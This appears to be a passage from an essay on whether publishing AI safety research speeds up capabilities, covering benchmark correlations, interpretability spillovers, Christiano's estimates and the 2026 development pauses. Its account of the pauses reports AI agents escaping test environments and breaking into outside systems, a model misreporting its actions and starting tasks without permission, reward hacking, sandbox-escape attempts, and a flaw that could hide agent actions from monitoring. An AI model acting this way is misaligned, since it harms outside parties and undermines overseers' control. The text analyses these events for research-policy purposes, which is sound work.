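Results from larger and newer sets of models support the main finding but suggest that the individual figures are fragile. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with one another, which supports treating capability as roughly one quantity. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same label, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

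One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias whose accuracy score ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. A question may ask which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say, and a model can answer wrongly because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

Desai and colleagues also found that tests agree partly because they share a format. They compared multiple-choice questions, exact answers and answers graded by an AI judge, and a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Some of the high correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore come from comparing one multiple-choice test with others. Format can't explain all of them, since MT-Bench, which an AI judge grades, still has a correlation of 78.7%.

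For AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, the correlations are less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety tests and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. In R-Judge, one of the safety tests, models must spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. The next table shows how some correlations changed as the researchers added models. A correlation of 1 in this table corresponds to 100% in the earlier one.

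| Safety measure compared with capability | Smaller set of models | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing harmless records in R-Judge | 0.85 (9 models) | 0.16 (20) |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

Chance could explain the last two changes. With about 20 models, even the sign of a correlation may depend on which models are included, and *Safetywashing* used only 26. Its jailbreak correlations were all negative, while Wang and colleagues' were slightly positive, though the two studies used different attacks.

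Capability can also distort a safety score by making a model better at harmful tasks. AgentHarm, another of the four tests, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score, but the score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

In Wang and colleagues' most encouraging result for safety research, models of similar capability differed considerably in safety depending on who had made them. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail test and more than half in the jailbreak test. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety in ways that scale alone does not, although the researchers had only a few models from each company and describe all their analyses as exploratory.

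*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, recommends that the field map out what it can and can't measure. Spillovers are mostly something it can't measure, because even a perfect safety benchmark wouldn't show who uses a method or what they build with it.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. It has safety uses, such as detecting whether a system is deceiving its users, but understanding a model could also help people design a better one.

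The usual example of a spillover is H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Transformers process text using a mechanism called attention, which requires a lot of computation when the text is long. H3 replaces most of the attention with a more efficient mechanism. Its designers used small artificial tasks to find out what earlier efficient designs couldn't do. One task came from interpretability research on "induction heads", the parts of a transformer that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. In the discussion between Christiano and Hendrycks, a commenter cited the H3 paper as a sign that interpretability might inspire better architectures.

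Hendrycks said that he couldn't name a case in which interpretability research had made a leading model more accurate. As far as he could tell, people who build models weren't getting useful insights from it either. Christiano thought the spillover was often far from zero, especially for work that reveals something important about what models are doing.

H3 doesn't contradict Hendrycks, because it wasn't a leading model. But his test would miss spillovers that make models cheaper without making them more accurate, and any that companies keep secret. H3 shows that a finding from interpretability can help capability researchers choose what to build. It is hard to tell how much of the result to attribute to that finding, since the designers might have thought of a similar task without it.

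Even a real contribution to capabilities can speed them up only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new architecture raises effective compute by 10% and that interpretability deserves 5% of the credit. At the earlier growth rate of 15x a year, the whole gain saves 13 days, and interpretability's share is about 15 hours. With 500 people working on alignment, the research would have to be worth about ten months of one person's work to justify publication. A substantial line of interpretability research could easily meet that threshold, but meeting it would be much harder if interpretability deserved most of the credit for something as important as the transformer.

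More recent evidence is indirect. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, rates how much AI companies want to automate various kinds of research. Interpretability gets 3.9 out of 10, while the five areas of capability research get between 8.8 and 9.4. The low rating suggests that companies don't see interpretability as a good route to stronger models. But the ratings combine the judgments of one person and three AI models, and they don't measure what companies do.

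### Oversight and robustness

The case for a large spillover is stronger in scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. One method, process supervision, rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning instead of only for the right answer. This lets overseers reject bad reasoning even if it reaches a good result, but the same feedback can teach a model to solve harder problems. *Safetywashing* observes that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" for process-based feedback and better mathematics, and calls many of the methods repackaged capability research.

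That criticism rests partly on benchmarks. Researchers built GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, to study how experts might get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Its correlation with capability is 77.7%, and Wang and colleagues use it as half of their measure of capability. A safety project thus produced a benchmark for capability research. Benchmarks can speed up progress because developers compete on them, but a single benchmark among many is fairly easy to replace.

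Oversight methods may still have safety value despite the correlation. GPQA measures how well a model answers, while an oversight experiment measures how much a method helps a person judge a given model's answers. A researcher who keeps the model fixed can learn something about oversight even if better models always score higher. *Safetywashing* warns that researchers tend to stop following such conventions once a test becomes popular.

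Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a system, is the best example of safety research that directly reduces capabilities. According to Hendrycks, making an image classifier more robust in this way lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. He added that if robustness research ever became the best way to increase accuracy, many capability researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should then move to something else. On this view, a field's spillover can change, so researchers can't rely on old measurements.

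### An estimate for the whole field

Christiano approached the question from the other end, by estimating the spillover of all safety research together. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes his three guesses, which he meant to be conservative:

- Safety researchers make up 1% or 10% of all AI researchers, depending on the definition.
- If they ignore spillovers, they speed up capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on capabilities directly.
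- Speeding up capabilities by a month is about 10 times as bad as speeding up safety research by a month is good.

The natural way to estimate the spillover is to multiply the safety field's share of researchers by how effective each is at advancing capabilities, relative to a dedicated capability researcher. If the field employs 10% of researchers and each is a tenth as effective, a month of its work produces one month of safety progress and 1% of a month of capability progress. If a month of capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the harm is 10% of the benefit. If the field employs only 1% of researchers and the other numbers stay the same, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

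| Safety researchers' share | Effect compared with direct capability work | Relative badness of acceleration | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 10 | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 100 | 300% |

A larger safety field makes the comparison worse because each person contributes a smaller share of a month's safety progress, while their effect on capabilities stays the same. This matches the earlier result that publication is easier to justify when the background ratio, R, is low.

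The relative badness is probably the least certain of the three. In the basic two-threshold model it would be 1, because a lost month removes exactly one month of alignment work. A value of 10 implies that the world's other preparation in that month is worth nine times as much as the alignment work. Christiano said the figure depends on how many other useful things are happening, and mentioned 2, 10 and 100 other categories as possibilities. He thought it had been much lower in the past and would rise as more of society responded to AI.

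Multiplying the 10% share by the 10% effect gives a speed-up of 1%, roughly in line with Christiano's estimate for the field in his discussion with Hendrycks. Christiano also guessed there that 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%. Using 3% in place of the 10% effect gives a speed-up of 0.3%, which reduces the harm to 3% of the benefit.

These are averages, and spillovers are probably very uneven. Suppose one project in twenty causes 90% of the field's spillover, and all projects are equally valuable for safety. In the 10% row of the table, the harm from each of those projects is 180% of its benefit, while for the others it is about 1%. One project in twenty then shouldn't go ahead in that form, even though the field as a whole does far more good than harm. Christiano's estimate is therefore a good argument against worrying about spillovers by default,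 but it doesn't show that a particular paper does more good than harm.

### Whether safety researchers have better ideas

One commenter rejected the assumption that safety researchers are bad at accidentally advancing capabilities. The commenter thought some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned with safety, because they are unusually good at imagining very advanced AI and look for designs more interesting than a bigger version of the same network. The commenter's main example was RLHF.

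Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many such ideas but thought most were irrelevant to progress. Capability researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and he thought the field had consistently overvalued cleverness relative to simply spending more on larger models. He described RLHF as an example of the simple approach. He thought that if people concerned with safety had sped up AI, it was almost entirely by recognizing the value of scale sooner than others, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

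This is a large concession about the influence of people who care about safety, but it is less informative about safety papers. Christiano pointed out that GPT-3 was a deliberate capability advance, not a by-product of safety work. Any account of whether the safety community as a whole has sped up AI should include GPT-3, even though c for an interpretability paper should not.

The table shows how much safety researchers would have to advance capabilities by accident for the objection to hold. With a 10% share and a relative badness of 10, they would have to advance them as much as they would by trying. With a 1% share, they would have to advance them ten times as much. That seems unlikely for the average researcher but possible for a few.

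*The Security Mindset* tries to adapt Christiano's factors to a single publication. Its three factors are how many people will use the paper for safety compared with capabilities, how much the safety users will advance capabilities anyway, and how the good of the safety work compares with the harm of the capabilities work. Readers can't simply multiply them, because a high value for the first favours publication while a high value for the second counts against it. Its author concedes that hard numbers are essentially impossible to find, and later endorsed the post less strongly after the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that newcomers wildly overthink the harm their work could do and can't answer such difficult questions about its indirect effects.

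### Whether automation is changing the background ratio

These estimates all describe research by people, and automation could change R if it helps one kind of research more than the other. The January 2026 forecast is about which areas will first progress ten times as fast as they do today. Its author scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors weighted by importance, such as the length of tasks and the need for new insights. A higher score means an area is easier to speed up.

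| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training and running efficiency | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

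Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. AI control is research on using systems safely even if they are misaligned. On these scores, most areas of capability research speed up before any of the safety areas. Pre-training is the exception because it needs so much computing power that extra labour helps less.

The result depends mostly on two opposing factors. Capability research has much clearer feedback, since researchers can usually tell whether a number went up, while safety research is much less limited by computing power. Both factors were given equal weight. If feedback had no weight, the two averages would be nearly equal, and if the weight on computing power were slightly more than doubled, safety would come first. Leaving out the risk that misaligned AI systems sabotage safety research narrows the gap only from 1.24 to 0.94.

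A commenter argued that the advantage in feedback may shrink. Once AI systems can do tasks that take weeks, testing whether a new system is better also takes weeks, unless researchers find a faster measure. Many safety experiments can still use short tasks. The author had spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to take its conclusions lightly.

We can add such a change to the earlier worked example, in which C is 100, R is 0.1 and A is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15. We assume that AI systems take over much of the research once capabilities are halfway to the threshold. The speed-ups below are invented.

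| Speed-up in the second half | Alignment work at arrival | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the same for both | 10 | 50% |
| Capabilities 10x, alignment 3x | 6.5 | 15% |
| Capabilities 3x, alignment 10x | 21.7 | 100% |

In the second row, R falls to 0.03 once automation begins. If automation begins at a certain level of capability, this fall doesn't lower the bar for a paper published today, because the research that the paper removes is today's, which has an R of 0.1. The same reasoning applies to the growth of the alignment field.

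Raising the later ratio would be a more useful response. The forecast recommends that safety researchers build tools to automate their own work, write detailed project proposals for AI systems to carry out, and turn vague safety problems into ones with measurable results. In the second row, a tool that raised the alignment speed-up from threefold to fourfold would add 0.5 units of alignment work. That would justify a spillover of up to 5 units of capability today, or half a year of progress in the example.

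But the forecast's author acknowledges that such tools could also speed up capability research. In the example, the benefit disappears if the tool raises the capability speed-up from tenfold to about thirteenfold. Software that helps an AI system run interpretability experiments may need few changes to run capability experiments, so tool builders could usefully measure this spillover before release.

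## When safety publications slow development

A publication can also have a negative capability contribution. A paper might reveal a danger so serious that a developer stops training its next model to deal with it. Publishing still changes the alignment work at arrival by a − Rc, but when c is negative, subtracting Rc adds to the total. With R at 0.1, a paper with a = 0 and c = −1 gives the world 0.1 more units of alignment work, so it is worth publishing even though it solves nothing. (The test a/c > R doesn't work for such papers, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality.)

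Slowing development gives alignment researchers more time only if it delays the arrival of dangerous AI. If 500 people work on alignment, each day of delay adds about 1.4 person-years of work. But if a company releases a product three months late and spends those months building its successor, dangerous AI may arrive no later than it would have otherwise.

### What has to happen for the arrival date to move

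A paper can slow AI most directly by persuading a developer to pause. The pause delays dangerous AI only if later work has to wait for whatever the developer stopped, and if the developer doesn't make up the time afterwards, for instance by using more chips. Rivals also limit the delay. If the nearest one is three weeks behind and keeps working, a two-week pause by the leader delays dangerous AI by at most two weeks, and a two-month pause delays it by at most three.

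Developers can also promise in advance to slow down if a test finds a certain capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, required the company to slow work on its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Such a promise affects the arrival date only if it covers training and internal use as well as release, the test finds the capability in time, and the company keeps its word. Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities but weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

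A promise to wait for safeguards also ends once they are ready. A paper that reports a danger may therefore start a pause, while a paper that offers a better way to contain or monitor models shortens it. The second paper then has a positive c, even though it makes no model more capable.

Safety findings can also support regulation, but many existing rules apply only when a company releases a model. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, gives several examples, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require large developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. To move the arrival date, a law has to restrict training or internal use, or make them more expensive. It also has to take effect in time and cover the developers who would otherwise get there first. OpenAI has asked California to extend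 SB 53 to cover monitoring models during training and evaluation, which would slow development more if the monitoring is expensive. Members of Congress called for new measures after the summer's incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, and one proposal is an AI Kill Switch Act.

Finally, safety work can attract people who would otherwise advance capabilities. Suppose a paper persuades 10 of the world's 10,000 capability researchers to switch to alignment, and that AI is ten years away. Christiano guesses that 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by 3%. At that rate, losing these ten would delay AI by about one day, provided their employers don't replace them. That day is worth about 1.5 person-years of alignment work. But the ten would also do 100 person-years of alignment work over the decade, so the delay is a minor part of the benefit.

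### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Both companies paused some of their work. The table lists the main pauses and the evidence cited for them, mostly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

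| Company | What it paused | For how long | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Partly restored "fairly quickly" | The July incident |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The July incident and tests of Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
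| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model's access to the internet in September |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside testers | Resumed by 31 August | Its own incidents |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | The same |

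OpenAI's tests of Astra were separate from the July incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It later confirmed the Critical rating. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, it released the model, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

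OpenAI's September training pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement on the dates.

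OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had delayed dangerous AI by the full 25 days, the alignment field would have gained about 34 person-years of work. But the true delay was probably much smaller. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments during the August hold, and Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record high in mid-August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how long the delays were. Its rivals may also have continued at full speed.

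The new monitoring may slow development as much as the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If developing a frontier model took 20% more compute overall, and effective compute otherwise kept growing 15-fold a year, the model would arrive about 25 days later. This is an upper estimate because the overhead applies to only part of that compute. The overhead also varies a lot between tasks.

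Anthropic's accounts are harder to convert into days of delay. The company doesn't say how much of its training used the higher-risk environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises). Earlier in the year, it had already discarded three days of training on one model because of signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But training could continue on unaffected tasks, and Anthropic may have made up some of the lost time later, since a model learns little of use from a broken task.

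In the spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which delays products more than research. It moved some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, which could delay more powerful models, but by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If a tenth of the field's capability researchers left for three months, Christiano's figure implies a delay of less than three days.

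### Delaying a release without delaying development

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at tasks with many steps, but it misreported its own actions more often than the previous version and sometimes began tasks without permission. OpenAI still plans to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for new GPT-6 models.

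The cancelled launch may therefore have had little effect on the arrival date. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back. It added that new requirements, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), slow "the pace of model releases". This claim leaves open how much the requirements slow research.

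*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's release can even do harm. Its main concern is an AI that a company uses internally to automate its research. If that AI is misaligned, or loyal to a few people, it can pass on its goals to a more powerful successor. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be able to pass the safety tests or outmanoeuvre the people who want to withhold it. Delaying the release does not stop the internal use that leads to this danger.

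Meanwhile, the gap widens between what the company has and what the public knows about. Governments and outside researchers have less time to react, and safety researchers can't study or use the best models. Anthropic had used Claude Mythos internally for about four months when the post appeared, and had not released it publicly. In August the company disclosed another unreleased model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

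A delayed release could even speed up development. In Gan's model of the takeoff period, customers use 45% of a laboratory's compute and capability research uses 50%. If withholding a model let the laboratory move a tenth of its total compute from customers to capability research, that research would go about 10% faster. A four-month delay would then bring dangerous AI about 12 days closer. But a company that relies on sales to fund its next training run would have less to spend.

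The best argument in the post against releasing a model is that release helps other developers with their own AI research. They can use the model to automate their work or train their own models on its outputs. Withholding it would slow them down, which might lengthen timelines if they were likely to reach dangerous AI first. The post describes this as plausibly the biggest downside of releasing models, but presents as a guess that the benefits outweigh it. Delaying release may also reduce misuse in the short term, and a company that gets used to delaying releases might later agree to delay development. These views are all tentative, and the post recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too.

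### What evidence led to the pauses

Neither company's account of its pauses cites a published safety paper as the reason. OpenAI cited the July incident, its tests of Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research. Its representatives differed on how much the incident mattered. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another such incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. *Path to Astra* also describes the two-week pause as time to strengthen the training systems after the incident.

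The Preparedness Framework would presumably have slowed some work on Astra even without the incident, and the incident would have warranted better security even if Astra had been less capable. Because both happened within about a month, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long either alone would have delayed training.

The clearest effect of a publication was on another company. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own investigation. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, adds in a letter that the review began two days after the disclosure, and that Anthropic's earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests it would otherwise have found the incidents. If so, OpenAI's publication led to Anthropic's pause. But the publication was an incident report, which OpenAI could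 publish only because something had already gone wrong.

Safety tests played a smaller part than intended. Anthropic concedes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has agreed to an independent review by METR. OpenAI had a similar experience before it disclosed the July incident. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model after limited use revealed failures that its evaluations had missed. The tests of Astra are the main exception, since they triggered a commitment before the model had caused any known harm.

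Published research may still have influenced that commitment. Months before OpenAI issued its framework, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed that developers use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide whether to train or release a model. Researchers had been writing about reward hacking for years before Anthropic stopped work to remove its causes. Without such research, the companies might have had no threshold for Astra to cross, or might not have recognized what they saw in training. But companies have their own reasons to make such plans, so the size of this influence is unknown.

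A published experiment could have a more traceable effect in future. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems to complete its tasks, which the company's released models did not do to the same degree. If this result led another developer to stop training and check its own environments, outsiders could date the delay and attribute it to the research. But the check might also give that developer better training data and faster progress, so c could still end up positive.

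Outside research can also lead developers to fix flaws without a reported pause in development. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. Reporting a flaw that is quickly fixed makes AI safer but probably delays its development very little.

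### When evidence of danger attracts investment

Evidence that a model is dangerous usually also shows that it is capable. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws and found new flaws in a browser and an operating system. A regulator could see this as a reason for controls, while a customer, an investor or a rival could see it as proof of what AI can now do. When the model came out two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." But investors don't always welcome warnings. Axios relays a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about doom, though another investor found the warnings credible.

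Christiano argued for sharing evidence about capabilities in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, now called METR, whose team was testing language-model agents. He wanted the team to share its tests, results and observations of what agents did well and badly. He was even willing for it to share small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

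He thought developers would take too few precautions if they underestimated their systems. They might, for example, protect a model too weakly against theft, or wrongly assume that it couldn't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what AI can visibly do. He estimated that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. If sharing cut the risk by 20%, acceleration would add back 2% to 4%.

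Christiano expected so little harm partly because the people pushing AI forward already had a good sense of what it could do, so published tests would mostly inform outsiders. Developers were also running short of chips, money and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would speed them up less and less. And since progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, he doubted that detailed knowledge of their weaknesses would help capability researchers much.

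He was even less worried about speeding up agents. Here too, he guessed that half of the lost time would be recovered later, because using up an overhang slows subsequent progress, though he found any share from 0 to 90% reasonable. The share recovered must average zero across all kinds of progress, because if everything moves forward by a day, AI arrives exactly a day sooner. He thought the share was above average for neglected areas, such as agent software at the time, and well below average for computer chips.

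One objection is that progress has momentum, so acceleration now leads to more acceleration later. Christiano thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite, but said he hadn't fully worked the question out. He also claimed that time is worth more later, when AI is more impressive and governments pay more attention. Another objection is that impressive AI adds little if most useful policy research comes from altruists who would do it anyway. He replied that the amount and quality of this research had increased as AI advanced.

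People might also object that a small group shouldn't take such a risk on everyone's behalf. Christiano agreed that small groups shouldn't act against the consensus on risk, but he believed most researchers who had thought about AI safety supported sharing, and said he would become more doubtful if he learned otherwise. He also argued that secrecy was not a safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could itself be catastrophic. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious that all his arguments favoured sharing, and explained that he had helped start the evaluation project because he already thought its benefits were much larger than its costs. ARC Evals was more cautious at first, and left the transcripts and the details of the agents out of its 2023 publication on GPT-4 and Claude.

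Later events have weakened his argument that agents are an unusually safe kind of AI. He expected them to work through steps that people could understand and would approve of, and thought they might become as useful as people before reward hacking became a serious problem. Developers have instead trained agents extensively with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic found reward hacking among the faults in its training environments. This weakens the case for publishing improvements in agent design but strengthens the case for publishing test results, because developers and governments have more to learn from those results if agents are less safe than he expected.

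## Who uses a published result, and how release can be limited

A paper adds to alignment or capability only if somebody reads it and uses it. John Wentworth began his 2022 post on privacy in alignment research by observing that usually nobody does. He wrote that the median paper gets about zero citations from anyone but its authors, that most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it, and that the median number of people who make any effort to use the result is also zero.

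Theory is even harder to use. Turning a theoretical idea into a working system takes months at least, and often requires further insights or tools that don't exist yet. Many clever ideas in machine learning fail in practice, so engineers sensibly ignore most ideas until someone shows that they work. Wentworth thought that an impressive demonstration or an author's reputation overcomes this indifference.

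Wentworth concluded that most theorists don't need to worry much about privacy. The exceptions are people who show off demonstrations, people with a following outside the alignment field, and people whose results would directly and immediately make AI much more capable. In the last case even a handful of readers is too many, because one of them might try the idea, notice the gain and produce a demonstration. He would not publish such a result, and might not tell anyone about it. He thought it worth guarding against spies only if the gain was very large and a government was likely to be looking, since a spy agency that stole a result would be unlikely to publish it.

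None of this gives the instruction-following method much protection. The paper demonstrates the method with better scores on standard tests, and engineers could apply it at once. A theorist can also lose protection later, because becoming well known or needing to show a working system draws readers to everything they published before.

### Readers who look in obscure places

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, worried less about the many engineers who follow trends than about a few pioneers working on the next big idea. He compared them to somebody trying to build the first rocket, who ignores the popular contest between fast trains and searches an obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles. His ideal solution was to work out the whole route to advanced AI without telling anyone and then avoid publishing any part of it, though he admitted that working out the route would be rather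 difficult.

Wentworth largely accepted the objection. There was so little technical work on abstraction, his own subject, that anyone who searched for it might well find his. He hoped they would also come across a lot of writing about alignment. Byrnes replied that he himself took useful ideas from AI researchers while ignoring their views on alignment, and that others could do the same with him.

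AI systems can also learn from published research. One commenter pointed out that a model in training has time to read everything, however obscure, and thought this was mostly good. Alignment papers in the training data could make models better at alignment research, though models might also learn to deceive from some of them. Another participant thought the effect was small, since a system able to take over the world could think of the same ideas itself. AI research assistants also make it easier for people to search obscure papers, so obscurity probably offers less protection now than it did in 2022.

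Vanessa Kosoy objected that obscurity makes alignment research less useful, because the research helps only if the people who build advanced AI know about it and use it. Kosoy added that other researchers have to build on it, and that many talented people will join the field only if they can win some recognition there. Wentworth answered that people who think hard about alignment know which questions to search for, while people who are merely pushing capabilities don't. Kosoy could imagine a company that would use alignment research if the research was famous, but would otherwise build unsafe AI.

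In the threshold model, both *a* and *c* depend on who reads the paper. Obscurity helps if it loses many capability readers and few alignment readers, and Byrnes and Kosoy each give a reason to doubt that it does. An obscure idea may also reach people who never read the original paper. Another researcher expected the field to grow a great deal, so that such an idea could pass through a long chain of papers and end up in a demonstration. This strengthens the earlier worry that most parts of a dangerous result may be public by the time anyone recognises the danger. The same researcher still thought most alignment researchers should work in the open.

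Readers can also misuse a result with no capability spillover. One participant in a discussion with Kosoy imagined a method that solves part of the alignment problem but leaves open whether a system might be deceiving its overseers. If large companies mistook the method for a full solution, publishing it could make things worse. Kosoy replied that the author could describe the method's flaws, and that many companies would proceed with or without a solution. The participant doubted that describing a flaw would help with readers who don't believe it matters. For such a paper, *a* could be negative even though the science is sound.

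### The case for keeping ideas among trusted researchers

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued that people should share ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. Far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and they have far more money. Alignment designs are also fragile, so changing a few details of a safe design may make it unsafe. Leake added that alignment researchers, if they are better at reasoning, probably need other people's ideas less than capability researchers do, in which case the average published idea helps capabilities more.

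Leake thought that repeating an idea can do harm even after it is public. People constantly overlook ideas that are available to them, so drawing attention to one can still speed up AI development. Readers who see an idea labelled as dangerous learn only that it is powerful. Leake made an exception for some research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, although even that might backfire if a reckless company used it.

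Leo Gao, a researcher who sympathised with caution, replied that Leake underestimated how hard it is to help capabilities. He said good ideas are rare, and even someone who has one struggles to convince others, because everyone is busy with their own agenda. He thought the scarce resource was knowledge of which ideas are correct. Another researcher agreed, and said people outside the leading companies easily overestimate how new their insights are. On this view, safety researchers will seldom advance capabilities by accident, because showing that a capability idea works takes experiments, and anyone running them should notice what they are doing.

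Gao's argument protects speculation much better than it protects the instruction-following paper, whose experiments show exactly which idea works.

Other replies compared AI with computer security, where people have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research that others might misuse helps attackers or defenders more. In their framework, the answer depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible. A software company can usually repair a flaw once it knows about it, but one person who agreed with Leake thought AI was closer to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because nobody yet has a reliable defence.

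Leake conceded that no infrastructure for private sharing existed, and suggested that researchers keep their ideas to themselves. One critic thought it never would exist, because a community big enough to compete with the AI companies is also big enough for them to infiltrate. The critic later softened this view and sketched a forum that records who opens each restricted post and freezes the account of anyone who opens too many. Somebody pointed out that a reader could still take screenshots of the posts.

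### What secrecy costs

One reply to Leake used rough numbers to compare how much publishing could speed up capabilities with how much not publishing could slow down safety research. More than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. So even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, and was as good at it as the people already there, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow down by half.

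In the earlier worked example, AI arrives in ten years and the field does one unit of alignment work a year. Suppose that safety publications speed up AI by the full 10%, so that not publishing would delay its arrival to year 11. The field would do 10 units of work by arrival if it published, but only 5.5 if it stopped publishing and worked at half speed. Not publishing increases the total only if it slows alignment research by less than about 9%. If safety research speeds up AI by less than 1%, as Christiano estimates, the slowdown would have to be less than 1%.

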